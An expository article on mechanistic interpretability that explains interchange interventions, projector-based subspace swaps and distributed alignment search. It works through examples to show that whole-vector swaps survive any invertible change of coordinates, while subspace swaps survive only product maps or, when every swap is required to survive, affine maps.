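# Which changes of coordinates preserve the results of subspace interchange interventions

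## What does an interchange intervention swap, and what does it mean to reparameterize a network?

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a neural network on one input and, partway through the computation, replaces some of its internal activity with the activity that a second input produced. If the output changes as it should when one particular piece of information changes, this is evidence that the replaced activity carried that information. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these experiments to test whether a network follows a given algorithm and to find where it stores the algorithm's intermediate results.

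One can rescale, rotate or mix the numbers a network computes at some layer, and adjust the weights applied to them so that the network still gives the same output for every input. An interchange intervention that replaces all the numbers at that layer gives the same result after any such change. If it replaces only part of them, it gives the same result after only some of these changes, and which ones depends on both the part replaced and the part left alone.

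### Base, source and site

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. An activation vector is the list of d numbers that a network holds at one site, treated as a point in d-dimensional space. A site is a place in the network, such as the residual stream at layer 8 and the third token. In BERT-base, an early and fairly small language model, d is 768.

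Every interchange intervention needs two inputs. The base is the input whose run the experimenter alters, and the source is the input whose activations are copied into that run. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a software library for these experiments, uses "The capital of Spain is" as a base and "The capital of Italy is" as a source. If a site holds the information about which country the sentence asks about, copying that information from the source run into the base run should make the network answer "Rome".

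The simplest version is the whole-vector swap, which discards the base's activation vector at the site and puts the source's vector in its place. It is a blunt instrument, since everything the vector holds moves at once. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, included it as a baseline on multiple-choice questions, where they wanted to tell apart two variables: the position of the right answer in the list and the answer symbol itself. The whole-vector swap located a variable successfully at some layers but did poorly on average, because it cannot separate two variables that share a vector. (Many papers call all of this "activation patching". Mueller and colleagues point out that the looser term also takes in experiments that set activations to zero or add noise to them, with no second input involved.)

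An addition problem from the same benchmark shows what a finer intervention should do. The base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The school method of addition carries a 1 in the base and nothing in the source. Suppose the experimenter could replace only the base's carry with the source's, leaving the digits of 17 and 25 unchanged. With a carry of 0, the school method gives 32 instead of 42, so a network that adds this way should also answer 32.

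### Swapping a subspace

Suppose a network's activation vectors are pairs (x, y), and the network produces (1, 2) on the base input and (3, 5) on the source input. Swapping x means taking x from the source and keeping y from the base, which gives (3, 2).

In a real network the information of interest rarely sits in one coordinate. It may lie along a direction, or a set of directions, that involves many coordinates at once. The general subspace swap therefore uses a projector, a linear map P with the property that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once (PP = P). The formula is

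h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base).

Multiplying out gives h_new = P h_source + (I − P) h_base, where I is the identity map. Any activation vector h splits into Ph and h − Ph, and the swap takes the first piece from the source and the second from the base.

Two subspaces determine P: its image, the set of vectors that P can output, and its kernel, the set of vectors that P sends to zero. Every vector can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a vector from the image and a vector from the kernel. The image is the swapped subspace, and the kernel is its complement, where the base's component stays unchanged.

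The kernel of P determines what information the swap takes from the source. If two source vectors differ only by a vector in the kernel, P maps both to the same vector, so swapping from either one into the same base gives the same h_new. The image of P determines how the swap can change the base vector, because h_new − h_base always lies in the image.

In the running example, we can vary the image and the kernel one at a time. The plain swap of x has the x-axis as its image and the y-axis as its kernel, so P(x, y) = (x, 0) and the result is (3, 2). If we keep the x-axis as the image but use the diagonal line y = x as the kernel, the projector becomes P(x, y) = (x − y, 0). The swap still writes only along the x-axis, but it now reads the difference x − y. This difference is −1 for the base and −2 for the source, so the result is (0, 2). If we instead keep the y-axis as the kernel and use the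 diagonal as the image, then P(x, y) = (x, x). This swap reads x, as the plain swap does, but writes the change along the diagonal, so the result is (3, 4). Saying "we swapped the x-axis" therefore doesn't fully specify the intervention, because the result depends on both the image and the kernel.

A projector is orthogonal if its kernel is perpendicular to its image, and oblique otherwise. The plain swap of x uses an orthogonal projector, and the two variants use oblique ones. Much of the literature uses orthogonal projectors with little discussion of the choice, since the image of an orthogonal projector determines its kernel. *ReFT* (2024), a paper on adapting language models by editing their activations, writes the swap as b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb), where b and s are the base and source vectors and the rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors, so P = RᵀR. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) uses the two-piece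 form, with an orthogonal projector built from a learned set of perpendicular directions.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a more general swap. They multiply the activation vector by any invertible matrix W, replace a block of the resulting coordinates, and multiply by W⁻¹. If D is the diagonal matrix with ones for the replaced coordinates and zeros elsewhere, their swap has P = W⁻¹DW. When the block consists of the first k coordinates, the first k columns of W⁻¹ span the image of P and the remaining columns span its kernel. The two sets of columns need not be perpendicular, so P may be oblique.

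### How distributed alignment search finds the subspace

Using the formula requires knowing which subspace to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find that subspace by training. The paper motivates the method with a network small enough to check by hand.

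The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if their values sum to more than 1.8, which gives the correct answer for all four input pairs. To test whether the first neuron holds the first input, we use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If it does, replacing the base's value for that neuron with the source's should change the first input to 1 and the output to "true". The base's hidden vector is about (−0.34, 0.94) and the source's is about (0.60, 1.28), so the swap gives (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54, and the output stays "false". Rotating both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees recovers (0, 1) and (1, 1). If we swap the first coordinate there and rotate forward again, the hidden vector is (0.60, 1.28), with a sum of 1.88. The output is now "true", as it should be if that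 coordinate holds the first input. The network therefore stores the first input along a direction that combines both neurons, rather than in a single neuron.

DAS automates the search for such a rotation. The researcher first writes an algorithm that might describe the network, picks one of the algorithm's variables, and chooses a site and a number of dimensions, k. Each training step goes as follows.

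1. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both activation vectors at the site by a rotation matrix R.
2. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
3. Rotate the result back with the inverse of R, put it in place of the base's activation vector, and let the network finish its run.
4. Run the algorithm on the base too, with the chosen variable set to the value it has on the source. Its output is the counterfactual label, the answer that the network ought to have given.
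5. Measure how far the network's output is from the label, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the gap.

The network's weights stay fixed, and only R changes. DAS searches among the projectors P = R⁻¹DR, which are all orthogonal because R is a rotation. The independence of the algorithm's variables does not require this orthogonality, since two quantities can vary independently along directions that meet at any angle. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, a plain-language introduction to the method, derives the right angles from that independence, which is not enough to establish them. Geiger and colleagues' definition of the swap allows R to be any invertible function, and they use rotations in practice partly because other maps are harder to implement efficiently.

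R is an example of an alignment map, an invertible map from activations to coordinates in which each variable of the algorithm has its own block. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment maps broadly enough to include non-linear ones. The original method requires the researcher to try several values of k, whereas a later variant, Boundless DAS, learns k together with the rotation, using soft boundaries that harden during training.

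Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. In one experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to judge whether two pairs of objects were either both equal or both unequal. The candidate algorithm computes "first pair equal" and "second pair equal" as intermediate variables. At the first hidden layer of a network 16 neurons wide, the best rotation learned by DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while a brute-force search over groups of individual neurons reached at most 0.60. At the third layer, DAS scored 0.50, which is chance level on a yes-or-no task.

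An IIA means little unless the reader knows that chance level and which swaps were scored. The figures just given come from the pairs that Geiger and colleagues trained on, whereas Grant and colleagues define the score on new pairs. Scores in recent work on language models span almost the whole range. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) looks for three mechanisms a model might use to choose between "he", "she" and "they". In a first search over layers, the best scores ranged from 0.60 for one mechanism in a small OLMo model to 1.00 for two mechanisms in Gemma-2-9B. Mueller and colleagues report 65% for the carry in two-digit addition at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B.

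*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for a carry in four-digit problems that had little success. Under a strict criterion, which required the exact counterfactual answer, two versions of a model succeeded on one (1.6%) and eight (12.5%) of 64 held-out pairs. The search covered only four layers and two positions, so the low scores rule out very little about the rest of the network.

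### Changing the coordinates without changing the network's behaviour

A network can be split at some site into two parts. The first part turns the input into an activation vector h, and the second part, f, turns h into the output f(h). A reparameterization is an invertible change of coordinates at that site which the second part undoes. The first part outputs φ(h) instead of h, where φ (phi) is any invertible map on the activation space, and the second part begins by applying φ⁻¹. The network's output is then f(φ⁻¹(φ(h))) = f(h), so it is unchanged for every input.

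When φ is linear and the network's next step is a matrix multiplication, changing that matrix compensates for φ without adding any computation. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) works through this case. If the next layer computes Wh and the new activations are Dh, for an invertible matrix D, then replacing the weights W with WD⁻¹ restores the old output exactly. The resulting network has the same architecture but different weights. Undoing a non-linear φ usually requires extra computation, and a transformer can absorb only some linear maps into its weights at a given site.

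A reparameterization is easy to confuse with an alignment map, since both are invertible maps on activations. The experimenter applies an alignment map, makes the swap, and then applies the inverse map, leaving the network itself unchanged. A reparameterization instead replaces the network with another one that behaves identically.

To compare experiments on the two networks, we need the transported intervention, which is the original intervention written in the new coordinates. It undoes φ, applies the original intervention, and then reapplies φ. Suppose that in the running example the rest of the network adds the two coordinates, so it outputs 3 for the base, 8 for the source and 5 after the swap of x. Let φ double x. The base vector becomes (2, 2), the source vector becomes (6, 5), and the later part of the network now halves the first coordinate before adding. The transported swap takes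 (2, 2) back to (1, 2), replaces x to get (3, 2), and doubles x again to get (6, 2). The output is 3 + 2 = 5, as before.

We usually want to know whether a result holds under a whole family of changes, and the natural families are groups. A group of transformations is a collection of invertible maps that includes the inverse of each map and the result of applying any two in succession. The rotations of a plane form a group. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) arranges three larger groups by size. Isometries combine rotations, reflections and shifts, and they preserve all distances. Similarities also allow one overall change of scale, which changes distances but preserves angles. Affine maps allow any invertible linear map followed by a shift, such as doubling only the x-coordinate, which is not a similarity. They can change angles as well as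 distances, but they still take lines to lines and midpoints to midpoints.

A result is preserved under a group if it comes out the same after every map in the group. A larger group is a stricter test, so fewer results pass it and passing is more informative. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, gives parallel analysis as an example of a measurement that fails. Parallel analysis estimates how many dimensions of a data set matter by comparing its pattern of variances with the pattern that remains after shuffling each coordinate separately. Karasan applied it to the activations of five language models before and after changes of coordinates that leave the models' outputs unchanged. In a control condition where the variance pattern of the activations stayed exactly the same, the estimated number of dimensions still changed for 1,141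 of 1,200 texts, because the shuffling depends on the choice of axes.

An interchange intervention's result is preserved if the network's output stays the same, even if the activation vector changes, as (3, 2) became (6, 2) above. The transported intervention undoes φ, swaps and redoes φ, and by construction it preserves the output for any φ. However, it need not be a subspace swap, because the three steps combined may not be describable by a projector. When φ doubles x, it is still a subspace swap, since taking the first coordinate of (6, 5) and the second of (2, 2) gives (6, 2) directly.

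## Why does swapping the whole activation vector give the same result in any coordinates?

A whole-vector swap keeps nothing of the base's activation vector at the site. In the original network, the experimenter inserts h_source and the later part outputs f(h_source). In a reparameterized network, the source run produces φ(h_source) at the site instead. The experimenter inserts that vector, and the later part begins by undoing φ:

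f(φ⁻¹(φ(h_source))) = f(h_source).

The map φ must have an inverse, but it need not be linear. In the running example, take φ(x, y) = (x, y + x²), whose inverse subtracts x² from the second coordinate. The base vector (1, 2) becomes (1, 3), and the source vector (3, 5) becomes (3, 14). After the swap, the site holds (3, 14). The later part of the network decodes this to (3, 14 − 9) = (3, 5) and adds the coordinates. The output is 8, the same as after a whole-vector swap in the original network. The experimenter doesn't need to know φ, because the procedure in both networks is to copy the whole vector from the source run into the base run.

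The site is often only one of several routes from the input to the output. If the experimenter swaps the vector of a single token, the other tokens keep their base vectors, which also affect the output. Let c be everything that reaches the later part without passing through the site. After the swap, the output is f(h_source, c_base) in the original network and f(φ⁻¹(φ(h_source)), c_base) in the reparameterized one. These are again equal.

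### What the map and the network must satisfy

Every part of the network that reads the site has to undo φ. In a transformer, this includes the attention heads that carry information from this token to later ones. It also includes the skip connection, which carries the residual stream around each layer so that the layer's output can be added to it. The skip connection is easy to overlook because it normally has no weights. Suppose the stream holds the single number 3, and the next layer reads it and adds 4, giving 7. Now let φ double the stream to 6. If only the layer halves what it reads, it still adds 4, but the skip connection passes on the 6 and the total is 10. The skip connection must also halve the 6 for the total to be 7 again.

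Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, works out this condition for a rescaling that varies with depth, where the residual stream after layer ℓ is multiplied by a positive number a_ℓ. For the network to compute the same function, the whole output of each layer, including what came through the skip connection, must be multiplied by an extra factor of a_ℓ/a_(ℓ−1). An ordinary skip connection has no multiplier to absorb this factor, so the rescaled network has a slightly different architecture. Mazaheri checked the construction on the language model Qwen3.5-9B, with a_ℓ equal to 1 below layer 20 and 2 from there on. No output score moved by more than 0.000014, which is rounding error at 32-bit precision. In the lower-precision bf16 format, the same construction drifted by about 3%, so two such networks should not be expected to give identical numbers in bf16.

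The map must also act on the swapped site alone. Suppose the two numbers in the running example are the activations of two different tokens, each with a one-dimensional vector. Swapping the first token's whole vector gives (3, 2) and an output of 5. Now let φ(x, y) = (x + y, y), which mixes the tokens. The base becomes (3, 2) and the source becomes (8, 5). Copying the first token's new vector gives (8, 2), which decodes to (6, 2), so the output is 8 instead of 5. The copied 8 includes the source's second token, 5, but decoding subtracts the base's second token, 2. Swapping one token replaces that token's whole vector, but it is a subspace swap in the longer vector that lists all the tokens together. The result stays the same if each token has its own φ, even if the maps differ.

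A map without an inverse loses information that the later part of the network may need. If φ(x, y) = (x, y²), the vectors (3, 5) and (3, −5) both become (3, 25). The original network outputs 8 for one and −2 for the other, and no later part can produce both outputs from the same vector. However, φ only has to be one-to-one on the vectors that the network produces, because a whole-vector swap never inserts any others. If y were positive on every input, squaring it would lose no information.

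### The same cancellation for any intervention

The proof is a special case of a result about causal models. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) describes a network as a list of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables. Let F be the function that takes a full list of values and returns the list that the mechanisms compute from it. A run of the network is a list v that F leaves unchanged, so v = F(v). An intervention I overwrites some of the computed values, so a run under the intervention satisfies v = I(F(v)).

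Let T be any bijection on these lists, meaning a map that pairs each old list with exactly one new list. The bijective translation of the model is the model written in the new variables. Its mechanisms are TFT⁻¹: undo T, apply the old mechanisms, and redo T. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, write the matching intervention in the same way, as TIT⁻¹, which is the transported intervention defined earlier. If v is a run under I, then

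T(v) = T I F(v) = (T I T⁻¹)(T F T⁻¹) T(v),

because each T⁻¹ cancels the T to its right. So T(v) is a run of the translated model under the transported intervention. The same argument with T⁻¹ in place of T shows that the translated model has no other runs. If T leaves the output variables alone, the outputs agree exactly. Geiger and colleagues prove the theorem from the opposite end: they start with an intervention that sets some of the new variables and construct the operation on the old variables that matches it.

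One of their examples of a bijective translation is the rotation that recovers the two inputs from the AND network's hidden vector.

A reparameterization at one site is the case where T applies φ to that site and leaves every other variable unchanged. A whole-vector swap maps every vector h at the site to the same vector, h_source. The transported version applies φ⁻¹, replaces the result with h_source, and then applies φ, so it maps every vector to φ(h_source). The source run produces this same vector in the new network, so the transported intervention is also a whole-vector swap.

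For a subspace swap the outputs also agree, but the transported intervention can be a different kind of operation. For example, the plain swap of x turns the base (1, 2) into (3, 2). Under the earlier map φ(x, y) = (x, y + x²), the new base is (1, 3) and the new source is (3, 14). The transported intervention undoes φ, swaps x and reapplies φ, which gives (3, 2 + 9) = (3, 11), and the network outputs 5, the same as the original network. Swapping only the first coordinate in the new network instead gives (3, 3), which decodes to (3, −6) and produces an output of −3.

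No other projector makes a subspace swap match the transported intervention here. In the new coordinates, the transported intervention changes the base by (x_s − x_b, x_s² − x_b²), where x_s and x_b are the first coordinates of the source and the base. With the base at (0, 0) in these coordinates, the source (1, 0) gives a change of (1, 1) and the source (2, 0) gives (2, 4). A subspace swap changes the base by P(h_source − h_base). Since P is linear, doubling the difference between source and base doubles the change, so the second change would have to be (2, 2).

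Zaghw and colleagues give an even smaller case, with two variables that can each be 0 or 1. Their map replaces the first variable with a new one that is 1 when the two old variables differ and 0 when they are equal. It leaves the second variable alone. Setting the first old variable to 0 is as simple as an intervention can be. In the new coordinates it becomes "copy the second variable into the first", because when the first old variable is 0, the two differ exactly when the second is 1. The outputs still match, but the operation no longer sets anything to a fixed value. (The paper also proves which maps always avoid this when the variables come in blocks, a result that bears directly on subspace swaps.)

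### What a whole-vector swap can locate

The invariant result can be nearly uninformative. If everything that passes from the input to the output goes through the site, the later part of the network receives only h_source after the swap and returns the source's own output. This happens in any network, whatever the vector encodes and however it encodes it.

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, ran such a swap on TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in a table from labelled examples. They copied the full residual stream from a clean run into a run with corrupted inputs, one layer at a time. Their recovery score, the change in the prediction divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted predictions, was about 100% at every layer. They call this "consistent with a highly distributed representation", but it is equally consistent with a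 representation that uses one neuron, because once the whole stream is clean the prediction must be the clean one. Their swaps of single attention heads were more informative, because the rest of the network kept its corrupted activations. On a second task, swapping one head at layer 5 recovered 13.2% of the gap, while swapping another at layer 17 moved the prediction away from the clean one by 25.5% of the gap.

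*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) avoids the problem by swapping the residual stream at only the last token before the model states its choice, on the grounds that swapping every position is uninformative. Even a single token's residual stream can be nearly the only path to the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that every update to the last token's position is added to its residual stream, so all the computation at that position passes through it. After a swap in the middle layers, later attention heads can still bring in information from other tokens. No attention heads remain after the last layer, so a swap there always gives the source's next-token prediction.

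Between these extremes, one-token swaps show where information sits. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", with "actor" in place of "linguist" in the other run. Swapping is effective at the subject's token in early layers and at the final token in late layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) follows a similar shift in more detail, in a model that has to prefer the right description for a name. The experiment copied activation vectors from a run with the original name into a run with a swapped name, and scored how much of the preference came back, from 0 to 1. On one set of prompts, copying the vectors at the name's tokens restored 0.93 at layer 12, 0.56 at layer 16 and nothing at layer 24. By layer 16, copying those at a different group of tokens, which the paper calls the marker,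 restored the preference completely. The description's tokens never restored more than 0.05. A change of coordinates that treats each token separately would leave all these scores unchanged, so the claim they support about the network's tokens and layers doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

A swap that has no effect is harder to interpret. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions that forbid a model to produce some target. It replaced the residual stream at one position with the one from a baseline run. In layers 0 to 17 this changed the target's probability by less than 0.01, according to the paper because later layers can still read the instruction from other positions. By layer 27 the same swap raised the probability by 0.38 when the model had obeyed. The small early effects show that the position wasn't yet decisive, but not that its vector held no information about the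 instruction.

A successful swap may not show where the network computed the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to produce the answer. Copying only the neuron's clean value into a corrupted run restores "Prize", even though the circuit also needs the head, because that value already reflects the head's output. Similarly, a whole vector late in a network can contain an answer that was computed elsewhere.

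Choosing the two inputs carefully helps narrow down which information accounts for a whole-vector swap's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in", so that the landmark changes while the language and the kind of question stay the same. Replacing the Louvre sentence with the Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would make the swap trace the language instead. But the swap still moves the entire vector, so it can't show which directions within the vector hold the relevant information.

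For that reason, researchers often start by swapping the whole vector. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) sweeps over the 12 layers and 15 token positions of a small language model to choose a site before looking for features in the vectors there. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a model compares numbers. It swaps the last token's full vector at layers 18 to 22 and finds the largest jump in recovery at layer 20, from 0.09 to 0.55. It then swaps only the two directions along which the activations vary most and compares the effect with that of the full swap. This partial swap keeps the rest of the base's vector, so its result can depend on the coordinates.

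## Which changes of coordinates turn a subspace swap into another subspace swap?

A subspace swap replaces the part of one activation vector that lies in a subspace with the corresponding part of another. A change of coordinates preserves the swap if swapping and then changing coordinates gives the same result as changing coordinates and then performing a subspace swap, possibly on a different subspace. A strongly non-linear map can do this for a single choice of subspace and complement, but only affine maps do it for every choice.

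### One subspace with one complement

A projector P splits each activation vector h into a swapped part p = Ph and a kept part q = h − Ph, so we can write h as the pair (p, q). Replacing the swapped part of a base (p_b, q_b) with that of a source (p_s, q_s) gives (p_s, q_b).

A change of coordinates φ turns (p, q) into a new vector, which again has one component in the swapped subspace and one in the complement. In general, each new component depends on both old ones:

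φ(p, q) = (α(p, q), β(p, q)).

Suppose we want to use the same projector in the new coordinates. Then swapping first and applying φ afterwards must give the same vector as applying φ first and swapping afterwards. Swapping first gives

(α(p_s, q_b), β(p_s, q_b)).

If we apply φ first, the swap takes the first component of the source's new vector and the second component of the base's new vector:

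(α(p_s, q_s), β(p_b, q_b)).

Setting the first components equal gives α(p_s, q_b) = α(p_s, q_s). Since q_b and q_s can be any two kept parts, changing q never changes α, so α depends on p alone. Setting the second components equal gives β(p_s, q_b) = β(p_b, q_b), so β depends on q alone. The map therefore has the form

φ(p, q) = (α(p), β(q)),

which makes it a product map. Conversely, every invertible product map passes the test, because both orders give (α(p_s), β(q_b)). Nothing in the argument requires α or β to be linear. They only need inverses, since otherwise φ would have none.

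The condition is symmetric in the two parts, so a map that preserves the swap of p also preserves the opposite swap, which takes q from the source and keeps p.

The condition also covers vectors that the network may never produce. The derivation applied φ to (p_s, q_b), a combination that need not occur on any natural input. A whole-vector swap inserts only vectors that do occur, so φ only had to be one-to-one on those vectors. For a subspace swap, φ has to behave as a product map on every pairing of a swapped part that occurs with a kept part that occurs, but its form elsewhere doesn't matter.

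For a smooth φ, we can check a weaker condition point by point: near each activation vector, one new component responds only to small changes in p, and the other only to small changes in q. This local test doesn't determine which component goes with which part, so the pairing can differ between separate clusters of activation vectors. For example, φ might leave (x, y) unchanged in one cluster and exchange the two coordinates in another. It keeps the coordinates separate within each cluster, but a swap from the second cluster into the first replaces the base's x with the source's y. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023), a paper on recovering the separate factors behind a data set, handles the same problem in one of its proofs by relying on the set of vectors being path-connected, meaning that a path inside the set joins any two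 of its points. On such a set, the pairing cannot change from one point to another.

### Three maps on the running example

In the running example, swapping x from the source (3, 5) into the base (1, 2) gives (3, 2) and an output of 5.

The first map, φ(x, y) = (x³, y), leaves the base at (1, 2) and sends the source to (27, 5). Copying the first coordinate gives (27, 2), which decodes to (3, 2), and the output is again 5. The map stretches the gap between the two x-values from 2 to 26, but the swap only copies a value from one vector to the other, so it makes no difference whether the network stores that value as 3 or as 27.

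The map φ(x, y) = (x, y + x²) breaks the swap because its second component depends on x. In the earlier example, copying the source's first coordinate gives (3, 3), which decodes to (3, −6) instead of (3, 2). The base's second coordinate contains the base's x² = 1, but decoding subtracts the source's x² = 9, so y ends up 8 too low. In general, the error in y is x_b² − x_s², where x_b and x_s are the x-values of the base and the source.

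This error disappears when the two x-values differ only in sign. If the network stores a yes-or-no variable as x = 1 or x = −1, then x² is 1 on every input and the map just adds 1 to y, so every swap in an experiment on that variable would come out right. The map is a product map on the vectors that the experiment uses, though not on the whole plane.

The third case is a general affine map, φ(h) = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed shift. It usually mixes the two parts, so the old projector no longer works. But another projector does. Applying φ to the result of the swap gives

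φ(h_base + P(h_source − h_base)) = φ(h_base) + AP(h_source − h_base).

The shift cancels when we subtract one new vector from another, so φ(h_source) − φ(h_base) = A(h_source − h_base). Multiplying by A⁻¹ recovers the old difference, and the right-hand side becomes

φ(h_base) + APA⁻¹(φ(h_source) − φ(h_base)).

This is the formula for a subspace swap with APA⁻¹ in place of P. APA⁻¹ is a projector because (APA⁻¹)(APA⁻¹) = APPA⁻¹ = APA⁻¹. A maps the image of P onto the image of APA⁻¹, and the kernel of P onto the kernel of APA⁻¹.

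For example, let φ(x, y) = (2x + y + 1, x + y). The base becomes (5, 3) and the source becomes (12, 8), so their difference is (7, 5). The new projector sends (x, y) to (2x − 2y, x − y), so it sends (7, 5) to (4, 2). Adding this to the base gives (9, 5), which decodes to (3, 2).

We can also find this projector from two rules that Yao and colleagues give for directions in activation space. A direction v along which an experimenter moves an activation vector h becomes Av in the new coordinates. A direction w used to read a quantity w·h becomes A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A applied to w, so that the quantity stays the same. A projector onto a single direction uses both v and w, because it maps h to (w·h)v. In the example, v and w both start as (1, 0), but v becomes (2, 1) and w becomes (1, −1), so the new projector maps (x, y) to (x − y)(2, 1).

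### Letting the subspace and the complement move

The affine case suggests asking whether a single swap is still a swap in the new coordinates for some projector P′, which need not equal P. The derivation is the same, except that α(p) now lies in the image of P′ and β(q) in its kernel. If φ and its inverse are continuous, the new subspace has the same dimension as the old one, and φ is a product map followed by an invertible linear map.

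We can test φ without knowing P′. If we swap in both directions, from source to base and from base to source, the two results add up to the sum of the original vectors because the P terms cancel. In the running example, (3, 2) + (1, 5) = (4, 7), which equals (1, 2) + (3, 5). So if the two transported results don't add up to φ(h_base) + φ(h_source), no projector matches the transported intervention. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that a projector exists. The map (x, y + x²) passes, but the previous section showed that no projector works for it.

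This test exposes a difficulty with the broader class. Cubing x turns the swap of x into a subspace swap. So does replacing the two coordinates by their sum and difference, and so does cubing the first coordinate again. Doing all three in succession gives

φ(x, y) = ((x³ + y)³, x³ − y).

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the two swaps give (1, 1) and (0, 0). The map φ sends these to (8, 0) and (0, 0), which add up to (8, 0). It sends the base and the source to (1, −1) and (1, 1), which add up to (2, 0). The sums differ, so the three steps together fail to preserve a swap that each step preserves on its own. The maps that take one given swap to some subspace swap therefore do not form a group. We can get a group by keeping the projector fixed, which gives the product maps for that projector, or by requiring the maps to preserve more swaps.

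### Requiring every subspace swap to survive

A much stronger condition on φ is that every projector P has a matching projector P′ in the new coordinates. This rules out all the non-linear maps above. The proof uses flats, which are points, lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts, whether or not they pass through the origin.

1. Fix a base and let the source range over the whole space. The results of the swap fill the flat that passes through the base and runs parallel to the image of P. In the new coordinates, they fill the flat that passes through φ(h_base) and runs parallel to the image of P′. Since P can have any subspace as its image, φ sends every flat onto a flat.
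2. Take a point, a line containing it, a plane containing the line, and so on up to the whole d-dimensional space. This is a chain of d + 1 flats, each strictly larger than the last. Because φ is one-to-one, their images also grow strictly at each step. The last image has dimension d, so the dimensions of the images can only be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to d. In particular, φ sends lines onto lines.
3. In two or more dimensions, a one-to-one map from the space to itself that sends every line onto a line is affine. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of affine geometry, whose many forms Artstein-Avidan and Slomka (2016), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Affine and Projective Geometry Revisited*, collect and extend.

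Conversely, the formula APA⁻¹ shows that every invertible affine map turns subspace swaps into subspace swaps. In two or more dimensions, no other maps do this for every subspace swap, so the common answer, "only linear maps", is right except that it leaves out shifts. In one dimension, every invertible map works, because the only swaps replace everything or nothing.

The cubic map, a non-linear φ, preserves the swap of x. It does not preserve a swap that reads x and writes the change along the diagonal, with P(x, y) = (x, x), because it bends the diagonal into a curve. With the base at (0, 0), the source (1, 0) gives (1, 1) and the source (2, 0) gives (2, 2). The cubic map sends these sources to (1, 0) and (8, 0), and the results to (1, 1) and (8, 2). Projectors are linear, so one that sends (1, 0) to (1, 1) must send (8, 0) to (8, 8), and none can match both results.

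Testing finitely many directions is enough to reach this conclusion. If a continuous φ turns the swap of a single direction into a subspace swap, it sends all lines in that direction onto parallel lines, because the same P′ has to work for every base. A map that does this for only d linearly independent directions can still apply a separate non-linear function along each one, as the cubic map does. Artstein-Avidan and Slomka prove that a continuous map has to be affine if it does this for d + 1 directions, any d of which are linearly independent. In the plane, the two axes and the diagonal are enough. For BERT-base, whose activation vectors have 768 coordinates, 769 such directions would rule out every non-affine continuous map.

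The requirement that parallel lines stay parallel is doing real work here. Artstein-Avidan and Slomka give a non-linear map of three-dimensional space that sends all lines in four directions to lines, even though any three of the directions are linearly independent:

(x₁, x₂, x₃) → (x₁ + x₃(x₁ − x₂), x₂ + x₃(x₁ − x₂), x₃).

A line in the x₁ direction keeps its direction, (1, 0, 0), at height x₃ = 0, but turns to the direction (2, 1, 0) at height x₃ = 1. The lines are still straight but no longer parallel, so no single projector can reproduce the swap of x₁ for all bases.

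A network's activations may also occupy only a limited region, which leaves fewer lines to constrain φ. Artstein-Avidan and Slomka report a theorem that, on a convex region, a one-to-one map that takes straight segments into straight segments is an affine map divided by the sum of a linear function and a constant. For example, the map (x/(1 + x), y/(1 + x)), defined for x above −1, sends the line y = 0 into itself but sends the line y = 1 into a line that slopes downwards at 45 degrees. Because these parallel lines don't stay parallel, the map doesn't turn the swap of x into another subspace swap. A map of this form keeps parallel lines parallel in every direction only if its divisor is constant, which makes the map affine.

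### Swaps of several blocks

Geiger and colleagues define the swap so that one intervention can take several components, each from a different source. If the activation space splits into several blocks and φ has to preserve the swap of each block against the rest, the argument for two parts applies to each block. Each new block then depends only on the corresponding old block.

Zaghw and colleagues prove a related theorem in the language of causal models. They start from a low-level model, such as the coordinates of a learned representation, and a high-level model whose variables are concepts that people understand. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the low-level one if each concept is a function of its own group of low-level variables, and setting a whole group to fixed values has the effect that the high-level model predicts for the concept. The definition comes from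 earlier work, and Geiger and colleagues use a version of it in *Causal Abstraction*. A subspace swap fits this framework when the subspaces are blocks of coordinates, because for a given source the swap sets a block to fixed values.

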